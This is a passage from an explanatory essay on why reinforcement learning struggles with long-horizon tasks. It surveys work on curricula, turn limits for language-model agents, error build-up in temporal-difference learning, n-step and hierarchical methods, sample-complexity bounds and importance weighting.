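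Ord claims that an hour of reinforcement learning offers a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of pre-training. Dividing his 3 bits by the two figures above gives 30,000 for R1 and 3 million for o3, which exceeds his upper limit, so the range is only rough. It also describes the models of 2025, and the ratio is presumably higher for attempts at longer jobs.

Ord calls these figures ceilings. A model may learn much less than the ceiling in either kind of training, and the kind with the higher ceiling doesn't necessarily teach more. An attempt can yield a full bit only on tasks that the model completes half the time. This is a problem for building very reliable agents, since a task that the agent already completes 99% of the time yields at most 0.08 bits per attempt.

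### Does the ceiling matter?

Partial credit helps when the extra detail in the score reflects what the agent did, as when a grader gives credit for each correct item on a list. A score with many possible values can carry more than 1 bit, and Ord notes that a 32-bit number would raise the ceiling to 32. He doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score, and the subscription firm illustrates why. Its outcome is already a number, the year's profit in euros. Suppose the firm knows that customers without the discount bring in 80 euros on average, and thinks it equally likely that customers with the discount average 80 or 78. One discounted customer's profit for the year then provides about 0.00007 bits about which average is right, because the random variation in profit is much larger than 2 euros.

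Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pre-training, such as the exact wording of a forum comment, is of little use, while learning that a program works is nearly always useful. And a model that has finished pre-training may already be able to approach a problem in many ways, in which case reinforcement learning only has to make the good ones more frequent. Choosing one approach out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. This seems to me the strongest reason not to assume that a millionth of the information brings only a millionth of the benefit.

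It is tempting to conclude that reinforcement learning must also improve more slowly as companies spend more on it, but a constant inefficiency doesn't imply that. Suppose a model's score rises by $b$ points with every tenfold increase in compute $C$, so that the score is $a + b\log_{10} C$. If reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount, its score is

$$a + b\log_{10}\frac{C}{10{,}000} = (a-4b) + b\log_{10}C.$$

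The curve shifts, but its slope is still $b$. The slope falls only if the inefficiency grows during training, which can happen when attempts get longer. If the length of an attempt increases in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many attempts, which halves the slope. Some evidence suggests that the curve shifts without changing slope if the horizon stays fixed during training. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) found that changing a task's horizon altered the coefficient of the scaling law but not its exponent. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) cites this result in support of its method.

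Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds despite the low ceiling because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. He expects the missing information to limit its breadth, with fewer gains on subjects the developers didn't train for.

### Changing only the number of steps

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so comparing benchmarks can't isolate the effect of length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with the same rules and the same kind of reasoning, varying only the number of actions needed to finish. In Sudoku, they changed the number of empty cells. They also used Rush Hour (a sliding-block puzzle) and web navigation. According to the summary on labindex, their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, and they ran checks on a 4-billion-parameter model.

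Lengthening the task, with no other change, could make the agent's performance collapse during training instead of levelling off. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the two problems described so far: the agent rarely finds a full sequence of correct actions by chance, and it can't tell which actions caused a failure.

Reducing the number of decisions helped. With macro actions, the agent does several things in one turn, such as filling three Sudoku cells at once, which turns 45 decisions into 15. But if the agent still gets each cell right 99% of the time, it fills all 45 correctly 64% of the time however it groups them. The gain must therefore come from something other than fewer compounding mistakes, perhaps from having fewer decisions that could have caused a failure or a shorter history to read. Subgoals also helped. An agent rewarded for each completed three-by-three block gets up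 to nine results from a puzzle instead of one.

Agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the study, gives the example of a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells that could solve some with 45. We would expect this if training improves accuracy per step and that accuracy carries over to longer puzzles. An agent that completes 90% of puzzles with 25 empty cells should then complete about 83% of those with 45. The same summary reports that the agents did not generalize to puzzles that required a technique they had not seen in training.

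Training can also make tasks longer than they need to be. *Agentic ESOpt* reports that, in Sudoku tests that build on this work, agents took a growing number of unnecessary turns as GRPO training went on, while agents trained with the paper's method stayed close to the shortest solution.

Skills learned on short tasks may not transfer to longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned four-step workflows perfectly by imitating correct examples, but completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none of the sixteen-step ones. It did better when trained directly on the longer workflows. One likely difference from Sudoku is that longer workflows gave the agent more and larger intermediate results to track, whereas a Sudoku board stays the same size however many cells are empty.

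### Starting with short chains

If information per attempt is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, it makes sense to use a curriculum, which starts with short tasks and lengthens them as the agent improves. Motwani and colleagues did this with their chains of maths problems, training for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to five. The model learned only from whether the final answer was right. The other trained models in the table used the same amount of compute.

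| Training | 1 problem (%) | 2 (%) | 3 (%) | 4 (%) | 5 (%) | 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

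Training only on chains of five made the model worse at them, while the curriculum nearly tripled its success rate. The random mix left the model far worse on chains than no training at all, even though it contained plenty of short chains on which the model could succeed, so something other than rare success probably went wrong in that run.

Motwani and colleagues also proved that a curriculum can exponentially reduce the amount of data needed. In their model of learning, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent initially gets each one right half the time. It completes the full task about once in a million attempts, so an update needs a batch of millions of attempts. Suppose instead that it trains on one step until it gets that step right 97% of the time, then on two steps, and so on.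 When the twentieth step is added, the agent gets through the first nineteen 56% of the time and completes all twenty 28% of the time, which is the lowest starting success rate of any stage.

The required batch still grows with the length of the task, though only linearly. In a longer task, the agent must be more reliable at each step before it moves on, and near that level of reliability the informative events are failures, which are rare. To finish a 40-step task as often as a 20-step one, the agent needs an error rate of about 1.5% per step instead of 3%, and therefore needs a batch about twice as large.

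The proof assumes that the agent already gets each new step right reasonably often and doesn't forget earlier steps while learning later ones. It also requires a short version of the task whose result can be checked. The subscription firm has no such version. It could shorten the episode to one month, but the discount looks good after one month and loses money over twelve, so the first stage of the curriculum would teach the agent to offer it. Even if later stages corrected this, each attempt at the full task would still take a year.

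Where short versions exist, they can replace some of the expensive long ones. Motwani and colleagues found that, with the total number of examples fixed, a mild shift towards short chains gave about the same accuracy but took more training compute. The gains also spread further than Ord's guess about narrow skills would suggest. The success rate rose from 5.1% to 10.5% on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 22.9% to 47.1% on propositional logic puzzles, where training on single problems had lowered it to 12.4%. Geometry got slightly worse, falling from 3.7% to 2.6%.

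A curriculum for Sudoku puzzles presented as images also helped most on the hardest tasks. In *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 3.9% of the hardest group of puzzles, and one trained with an adaptive curriculum solved 21.9%. On the easiest group, the curriculum did no better than DAPO, a variant of GRPO that samples its training problems more selectively.

### Raising the turn limit

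For agents that browse the web or operate software, developers often can't build a series of increasingly long tasks. They can instead limit how many turns the agent may take and raise the limit during training. This is a looser form of curriculum, because the tasks stay the same and a low limit makes the long ones impossible to finish.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared web agents trained with a limit of 10 turns, a limit of 30, or a limit that rose from 10 to 30. Zhang, Meng and colleagues ran similar experiments on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and shopping, and on BFCL, which tests how well agents call software functions over several turns. They compared fixed limits of 15 and 50 with two rising schedules and with their own method, Elastic Horizon, which can also lower the limit.

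| Benchmark and model size | Short limit (%) | Long limit (%) | Rising limit (%) | Elastic Horizon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, 12B | 59.1 | 45.2 | 64.8 | – |
| WebArena, 12B | 23.8 | 19.0 | 26.1 | – |
| AppWorld, 7B | 21.5 | 31.1 | 36.2 and 37.3 | 39.5 |
| AppWorld, 14B | 56.6 | 65.8 | 60.1 and 67.5 | 77.9 |
| BFCL, 7B | 66.9 | 60.4 | 55.8 and 69.1 | 71.6 |
| BFCL, 14B | 68.8 | 64.1 | 70.2 and 70.5 | 73.6 |

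Starting with a long turn limit helped only on AppWorld, where tasks require coordinating several apps. On WebVoyager, it left the agent below the original model's score of 55.8%. Shen and colleagues saw the agent with 30 turns begin to explore aimlessly. In a smaller experiment, they found that agents with long limits initially treated moves like "go back" or trying random links as the cause of their successes.

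The evidence on which websites benefit from long turn limits is mixed. In the smaller experiment, long limits helped on WebArena's content-management site, which requires a lot of exploration, and made little difference on its simpler discussion forum. On the full benchmark, however, the agent solved 9.7% of the content-management tasks with a 30-turn limit, 15.6% with a 10-turn limit and 15.5% with the rising limit. On WebVoyager, the rising limit did much better than either fixed limit on BBC News and the Cambridge dictionary, but worse than the 10-turn limit on Amazon and GitHub. On those last two sites, the agent sometimes went to a search engine when the site's own filters would have been enough.

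Elastic Horizon sets the turn limit from the lengths of the agent's recent successful attempts. It finds the number of turns within which 90% of them finished, adds 10, and moves the limit a tenth of the way towards that target after each training step. If 90% of successes took at most 22 turns and the current limit is 50, the target is 32 and the next limit is about 48. Zhang, Meng and colleagues designed it this way because they found that extra turns stop helping beyond some point. On AppWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model's best-of-eight score rose from about 17% with 10 turns to about 60% with 30, then stayed roughly level up to 60 turns while the compute used kept growing. The method can't do much when success is so rare that there are no successful attempts to measure, as at the bottom of the table of 99%-reliable steps.

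Even an agent that has learned to persist usefully can do worse if it persists too long. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training (2026)* compares agents that learned command-line work from examples of different lengths. Agents with longer training horizons did better on tasks that required recovering from errors. On tasks that agents with shorter horizons could already do, the longer-horizon agents kept working after they had a correct solution and sometimes broke it. On one text-editing task, doubling the training horizon nearly doubled the length of the runs and reduced successes from five out of eight to three out of eight, though this is a small sample.

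*Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the limit further, from 25 turns to 50 and then 75, for an agent that researches questions using text and images. The agent's validation score improved after each increase. A comparison run with 75 turns from the start did no better early on and then declined. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the turn limit, because the 75-turn run received guidance from a stronger model throughout, whereas the main run dropped the guidance after five steps. A 25-turn run that kept the guidance for ten steps also declined. In the main run, the agent used far fewer turns than the limit allowed, with its average number of tool calls rising from 14 to 22. *KLong* (2026) describes a similar schedule that extends time limits instead of turn limits.

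Tang and colleagues also gave partial credit, using a language model to grade each answer between 0 and 1. Collecting the 512 attempts for one training step still took an average of 15 minutes during the first five steps and 25 minutes after that, and the agent learned from them only afterward.

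## How errors build up when an agent learns from its own estimates

An agent can learn before an attempt ends if it can already estimate how the rest will go. After one month, the subscription firm knows what a new customer has brought in so far. If it can estimate what customers like her bring in over the remaining eleven months, it can add the two numbers and use the total to correct its estimate of her value at sign-up. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, consider it the most central and original idea in reinforcement learning. Sutton, in his 1988 paper on the method, describes Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as the best-known early example. The program compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to adjust the earlier evaluation.

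Suppose an agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$. The one-step update is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\right].$$

The target, $r+\gamma V(s')$, is the reward the agent just received plus its discounted estimate of future rewards. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the target and the current estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the update closes. Q-learning applies the same idea to Q-values and assumes the agent will next take the action with the highest Q-value, so its target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.

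### A chain of five states

Suppose an agent walks through five states, A to E, and receives a reward of 1 when it leaves E. All its estimates start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1. In each sweep, the agent updates every state once, starting with A.

| After sweep | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
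| 4 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first sweep, the agent learns nothing about A to D, because it updates each state's estimate from the next state's, which is still 0. With each further sweep, the reward affects the estimate for one state earlier, so a chain of 1,000 states would need 1,000 sweeps to update the first state's estimate. Updating E first and working backward would take only one sweep, but agents with neural networks usually learn from records in random order.

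An agent that waited until the end of a single attempt could fill in all five values at once. But its estimates would contain noise from the whole episode, whereas a one-step target contains noise from only one step.

### How a small error grows

The final row of the table is exact because the agent stores each value separately. A neural network has to fit millions of states with the same set of numbers and usually misses its targets by a little. Suppose every update leaves the estimate too high by $\varepsilon$. The estimate for E is then off by $\varepsilon$. The target for D contains $\gamma$ times that error, and the update for D adds another $\varepsilon$ of its own. For a state $k$ steps from the end, the total is

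$$\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} < \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The error can therefore grow 100-fold when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000-fold when $\gamma = 0.999$. If future rewards are not discounted, the error after $k$ updates is $k\varepsilon$. Suppose each monthly update at the subscription firm overstates the profit from customers who receive a discount by 0.2 euros, while the estimate for other customers is correct. After twelve updates, the error is 2.4 euros, so a discount that loses 2 euros appears to gain 0.4 euros.

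The total of $100\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ is the worst case. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would partly cancel, and the typical total would be about $7\varepsilon$. But Q-learning pushes errors upward because it uses the highest Q-value in the next state, and the highest estimate is often one that is too high. If two actions are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate overstates the true value by 0.56 on average.

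Errors shared by two actions' Q-values cancel when we subtract one from the other. But the actions lead to different states, whose value estimates may have different errors, and the treatment effect is often much smaller than either Q-value.

### What a lower discount factor costs

Lowering the discount factor limits how far errors can build up, but it also makes the agent short-sighted.

| Discount factor | Greatest growth of an error | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
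|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10-fold | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100-fold | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000-fold | 90% | 37% |

Lowering the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.99 reduces the limit on the error tenfold, but it reduces the weight of a reward 1,000 steps away about 8,500-fold. This makes the late reward harder to distinguish from the error.

Much milder discounting can reverse a decision. The earlier offer gains 8 euros in month one and loses 10 later. With a discount factor of 0.95 per month, and the loss spread evenly over the other eleven months, the loss counts for only 7.45 euros. The agent would then estimate a gain of 0.55 euros per customer and make the offer to everyone.

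A lower discount factor can make an agent more cautious and keep it from fitting its data too closely, as Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) point out in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. But they rule out using one for long tasks with sparse rewards, such as reaching a distant goal.

### A billion recorded steps

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough data could overcome the problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try actions itself. They generated up to one billion recorded steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount.

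In one task, a robot arm has to move eight cubes into given positions. Two others use Lights Out, a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze. The records came from scripted robots that moved random cubes, pressed random buttons or walked to random places, so an agent had to combine pieces of behaviour to reach goals that the scripts did not target. To rule out other causes of failure, Park and colleagues gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed some test goals that required going beyond the records.

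They tried four standard methods, one that copies the recorded actions and three that also learn values. None solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps, and all scored zero on the eight-cube task. On the other tasks, success often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. One of the value-learning methods, CRL, doesn't use temporal-difference learning. With 100 million steps, it completed the maze 76% of the time, compared with 17% and 36% for the two that do, although its results varied widely between runs.

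The records were good enough, since the same methods generally improved with more data when trained on records from the same scripts for versions with two cubes or 16 buttons. Park and colleagues also trained models up to 35 times larger. The largest had 591 million parameters and took eight days to train. The larger models did somewhat better on some tasks but didn't master them, and performance sometimes fell. Eight other changes, including Transformers, lower learning rates and five times as much training, didn't solve the problem either, though several helped in the maze. An even larger model with a lower learning rate might have done better, but they didn't have the resources to train one.

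### The combination lock

Moving eight cubes takes longer than moving two, but it also involves far more possible arrangements. Park and colleagues therefore built a toy task that varies only in length. The agent moves along a row of states and chooses between two actions in each. The correct action moves it forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start, so it has to memorize the whole combination. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the end. The true value of a state is then minus the number of steps left, which makes the agent's estimates easy to check.

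Park and colleagues compared ordinary one-step Q-learning with a 64-step version, which adds up 64 actual rewards before it relies on an estimate. In their longest lock, which has 4,096 states, information from the end has to pass through about 4,096 updates to reach the start with the one-step method, but only 64 with the 64-step version.

As the locks got longer, the one-step agent's success rate fell faster. Both agents' estimates were about equally close to their training targets, but the one-step agent's estimates were much further from the true values, and this error grew with distance from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower-moving targets helped little or not at all.

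The training error is a poor warning sign of this buildup because it compares one estimate with another. If every estimate in a 1,000-state lock is too high by 0.1 relative to the next one, the training error is small at every state, but the errors add up to 100 in the estimate at the start.

The experiment's records favored the 64-step method. They consisted of runs of 64 right actions and runs of 64 wrong ones, so a mistake never followed a right first action. Real records usually mix right and wrong actions within a run.

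### Using several real rewards at a time

The 64-step method is an example of an $n$-step return, which uses the target

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{n-1}+\gamma^n \max_a Q(s_n,a).$$

Errors now pass through one update every $n$ steps, so the limit on the total error falls from $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^n)$. Park and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.999$ and $n = 50$ for the cubes and the maze, which lowers the limit from $1{,}000\varepsilon$ to about $20\varepsilon$ if each update is still off by the same amount.

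A larger $n$ reduces this bias but raises the variance, because the target includes more chance events. If $n$ covers the whole episode, the agent no longer learns from its own estimates, and the target again contains all the noise of the full episode. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) add in *Transitive RL* that $n$-step returns shorten the chain of updates only by a constant factor. A task ten times longer needs an $n$ ten times larger to keep the number of updates the same.

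Old records introduce another bias. Suppose the firm once gave discounts and then annoyed the same customers with daily emails for three months. A three-month return would count the damage from the emails against the discount, even if the firm has since stopped sending them. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) describes the general problem, in which a good action gets too low a value because the recorded actions after it were poor. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) also notes that it becomes unclear which policy the learned values describe, because they depend partly on the old policy, which chose the first $n$ actions, and partly on the new one.

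The evidence on how large $n$ should be is mixed. With 100 million recorded steps, $n$-step returns raised one method's success in the giant maze from 36% to 91%. But Abraham and colleagues found that performance in the same maze got worse as $n$ grew. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because their agents could also collect new attempts, while those in the earlier study learned only from records. The results suggest that developers have to choose $n$ separately for each task and training set-up.

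Abraham and colleagues propose using the recorded actions as a limit instead of a target. Acting as well as possible from now on can't be worse, on average, than following the recorded actions for a while and then acting as well as possible. If the recorded rewards plus a later estimate exceed the current estimate, their method raises the current estimate. If a later estimate implies that the agent could have done better by delaying its best behaviour, the method lowers that later estimate. The method outperformed both one-step and $n$-step learning on a range of simulated robot tasks and took about as long to run. But the rule holds only on average, and the method checks it against single runs. When outcomes depend on luck, good luck can push an estimate too high, which would be a serious drawback for the subscription firm.

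*Transitive RL* avoids the long chain of updates by combining estimates for the two halves of a route. If a robot can get from A to B in 500 steps and from B to C in 500, it can get from A to C in at most 1,000. In the best case, the agent can reach an estimate for 1,000 steps in about ten rounds of combining. If each update overstates a distance by 0.1%, the estimate is more than 70% too high after 1,000 one-step updates, but only 1% too high after ten rounds of doubling.

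In the maze and the two Lights Out puzzles, this method succeeded 79%, 97% and 51% of the time, compared with 3%, 19% and 13% for one-step learning. It matched the best $n$-step version on each task without anyone having to choose $n$. It works only for goal-reaching tasks, and its estimates are biased when the same action can have different results. Park, Oberai and colleagues leave open whether it can be extended to other rewards or to random outcomes.

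### Choosing a subgoal first

Even an agent with perfect value estimates has to turn them into actions. In a large maze, the right next step towards a distant exit depends on the layout of the whole maze, and that rule may be too complicated for a network to learn easily. A two-level policy divides the task. The upper level picks a subgoal, such as a place the agent could reach in 50 steps, and the lower level picks the actions to get there. Each level then has a shorter sequence of decisions to make, much as macro actions shortened the sequence for the Sudoku agents.

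Park and colleagues combined a two-level policy with $n$-step returns in SHARSA, which first learns from the records which states tend to follow after 25 or 50 steps on the way to a given goal. To act, it proposes 32 such states as subgoals, scores them with an $n$-step value function and chooses the best. A lower-level policy that copies recorded behaviour then chooses actions to reach that subgoal. Because the value function estimates how well the recorded behaviour does, rather than the best possible behaviour, updating it doesn't require taking a maximum over uncertain estimates. A variant, double SHARSA, also proposes and scores several actions at the lower level.

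The table compares these methods with SAC+BC, a standard method that learns values by one-step updates and stays close to the recorded actions. Success rates were measured after training on a billion steps for the cubes and puzzles, and on 100 million for the maze.

| Method | Eight cubes (%) | 20 buttons (%) | 24 buttons (%) | Giant maze (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with $n$-step returns | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
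| Copying, one level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Copying, two levels | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

The agent did much better on the puzzles and the maze when it used $n$-step returns, but it did not improve on the cubes until the policy had two levels. Error accumulation therefore can't fully explain the failures. SHARSA was the only approach that did reasonably well on both puzzles and scored above zero on the cubes. However, it did worse in the maze than $n$-step returns alone, and on the cubes it did no better than two-level copying, which learns no values.

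Park and colleagues acknowledge that no method mastered all four tasks. Two levels reduce the build-up of errors but don't eliminate it, and SHARSA assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible over short stretches. More data didn't always help. On the cubes, SHARSA's success rate fell from 36% with 100 million steps to 21% with a billion. It also seems to need unusually large datasets. When Zhou and colleagues ran it on datasets of the usual size, without the simplified goal descriptions used in the original study, it succeeded 5% of the time with two cubes and 2% with three.

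### Why distant goals teach less about the next action

Agents that only copy actions also failed on the long tasks, even though they have no value estimates in which errors could build up. Zhou and colleagues found another reason for this failure. Developers often train goal-reaching agents on recorded runs, treating a state the robot reached later in a run as the goal it had been pursuing. Zhou and colleagues varied how far ahead these goals lay. During testing, a perfect planner gave every agent a series of nearby subgoals, so no agent had to aim for a distant goal.

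Agents that learned by copying did much worse, even at reaching nearby goals, when they were trained on more distant ones. Agents trained with reinforcement learning declined less, and how much they declined depended on the method. Distance alone doesn't explain the decline, because agents could still do well when their training included some distant goals among many near ones. Every method also got worse when the researchers replaced some of the goals with unrelated states from the records.

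Their explanation is based on how much a goal reveals about the next action. Suppose a robot has to move three cubes and is equally likely to start with any of them. The state of the table a few seconds later shows which cube it picked up first, providing about 1.6 bits of information. The final arrangement provides none, because all six possible orders lead to it. Similarly, the final state may not show a mistake that the robot later corrected. Zhou and colleagues proved that, if the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state, a later state can never reveal more about an action than an earlier one.

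In the cube example, the first choice has no effect on the final arrangement. But the robot still has to pick up one of the cubes, and a network trained mostly on uninformative goals can learn to ignore goals. Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly the agents' actions responded to small changes in their inputs. They found that training on distant goals made the agents respond less to the goal and more to the current state, even when the goal was close. This measure is local and doesn't directly estimate how much information a goal provides.

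One remedy is to train a separate policy on nearby goals and use it as a teacher. The main policy learns to match both the teacher's actions and how those actions change when the state changes slightly. Adding the second part raised success from 40% to 57% with two cubes, from 4% to 30% with three, and from 26% to 41% on a 16-button puzzle. With four cubes, the full method's success rate was only 3%. On a simpler nine-button puzzle it was 15%, far below the 95% of a standard value-learning method. Matching how the teacher's actions change also increased training time by about 60% on the four-cube task and nearly fourfold in the giant maze.

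## How much data is needed, from fresh attempts and from old records

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, but each attempt also contains more steps to learn from. Until 2020, researchers did not know whether a longer horizon by itself means an agent needs more attempts to learn, even in a world with only a few states.

### Does a longer horizon require more attempts?

Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal posed the question in *Open Problem* (2018). In the best results of the time, the number of episodes hardly depended on the horizon $H$, and they suspected that a technical assumption was hiding the difficulty. Most of those results limited the reward at each step to $1/H$, which rules out tasks where a single reward at the end decides everything. Jiang and Agarwal proposed limiting only the total reward, to at most 1 per episode. They conjectured that an agent would then need at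 least on the order of

$$\frac{SAH}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the learned policy's expected return may fall short of the best possible. With 10 states, 2 actions, 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 2 million episodes. A problem with the same states and actions but only one decision needs on the order of $SA/\varepsilon^2$, or 2,000.

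The conjecture was false. Ruosong Wang and colleagues refuted it in 2020 with an algorithm whose number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, although its running time was exponential. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, then found a fast algorithm that needs about

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes, again multiplied by logarithms. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, so it keeps trying them until the data rule them out.

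Two later results removed the logarithm. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives a bound that is exponential in the number of states. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one that matches the one-step minimum when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The last column below uses the example above and omits constants and logarithms, so it supports only rough comparisons.

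| Result | Episodes | Growth with the horizon | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectured minimum, 2018 | $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ | proportional | 2 million |
| First refutation, 2020 | $S^5A^4/\varepsilon^3$ | logarithmic | 1.6 billion |
| Fast algorithm, 2020 | $SA/\varepsilon^2 + S^2A/\varepsilon$ | logarithmic | 4,000 |
| First bound without the horizon, 2021 | $(SA)^{O(S)}/\varepsilon^5$ | none | about $10^{18}$ |
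| Bound of 2026 | $SA/\varepsilon^2 + S^8A^3/\varepsilon$ | none | 8 billion |
| Minimum for one decision | $SA/\varepsilon^2$ | – | 2,000 |

Removing the logarithm is mostly of theoretical interest. In this example, the 2026 bound beats the fast algorithm's only if the horizon is a number with more than 800,000 digits.

A rough calculation shows why the horizon drops out. Suppose the agent has completed $n$ episodes and tried every combination of state and action about equally often. It then has $N = nH/(SA)$ observations of each. If chance at step $h$ changes the expected return by an amount with variance $v_h$, the agent's estimate of what that step leads to is off by about $\sqrt{v_h/N}$. Over the whole episode, the errors add up to at most

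$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\frac{v_h}{N}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{H\sum_h v_h}{N}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{H}{4N}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{SA}{4n}}.$$

The middle step works because the variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the return, which is at most ¼ when the return lies between 0 and 1. A longer episode has more steps at which to make errors, but it also provides proportionally more observations, so $H$ cancels. The full proofs also have to handle states that are hard to reach.

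### What the result leaves out

The bounds are on the number of episodes and don't include how long each one takes. Li and colleagues note that any algorithm needs a number of individual steps at least proportional to the horizon. The subscription firm would still have to wait a year for each customer's result.

In the bounds, $\varepsilon$ is also a share of the largest possible return. If the firm followed its customers for ten years, and the largest possible profit grew tenfold, the $\varepsilon$ for an error of 2 euros would shrink to a tenth, and the term $SA/\varepsilon^2$ would grow a hundredfold. The bounds are therefore consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the firm needed 12 times as many customers to detect the same 2 euros over a year as over a month.

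A nearly optimal agent may also have failed to learn many individual effects. In the toy task with 100 choices between up and down, each choice is worth 1% of the largest return, so an agent that comes within 10% of the best policy can get ten choices wrong. To get every choice right, it needs to reduce $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to below 0.01, which multiplies the main term by 100. In a task with twice as many such choices, $\varepsilon$ has to be half as large, which multiplies the main term by another factor of four.

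Everything so far assumes that the rules of the world are the same at every step. If they differ from step to step, an observation from step 3 doesn't help at step 700, and the agent has to learn $SAH$ combinations instead of $SA$. Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues agree that the amount of data needed must then depend on the horizon. The number of episodes needed is multiplied by $H$, which gives the 2018 figure again.

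Longer tasks usually have more states, too. In the combination lock from the previous section, the number of states equals the length of the lock, so even the best bound grows with length. For a language-model agent, the state is everything it has read and written so far. If it makes 500 decisions with only two options each, there are more than $10^{150}$ possible histories, so any bound that depends on the number of states is useless. Neural networks get around this by treating similar states alike, which may greatly reduce the data they need, but these theorems don't cover that.

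The algorithms in the proofs also explore systematically, which language-model agents generally don't. In RAGEN, a 2025 study that Zhang cites, agents that got feedback only at the end of an episode settled into repeating safe behaviours. Outside a laboratory, exploring can be expensive or dangerous, and an agent often can't start again from the same position. For example, a firm that tries out unusual prices changes what its customers expect.

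### Reweighting old records

The subscription firm already has years of records, so it might prefer not to make fresh attempts. The records show what happened under its old policy, but the firm wants to know the value of a new one. Researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation. The standard method is importance weighting, which gives a record more weight if the new policy would have produced it more often than the old one did.

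Suppose the firm offered the discount to a random half of its customers and wants to know what would happen if it offered it to 80%. Customers with the discount should count $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ times, and the others $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ times. If the two groups bring in 78 and 80 euros on average, the weighted average is

$$0.5\times 1.6\times 78 + 0.5\times 0.4\times 80 = 78.4,$$

which is exactly what the new policy would bring in per customer.

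The same idea works for a record $\tau$ with many decisions. Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of the whole record is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

To get the weight, we divide this by the same expression for the old policy, $\pi_0$. The starting probability and the transition probabilities $P$ appear in both and cancel, so the firm doesn't need to know how customers react to anything. What remains is

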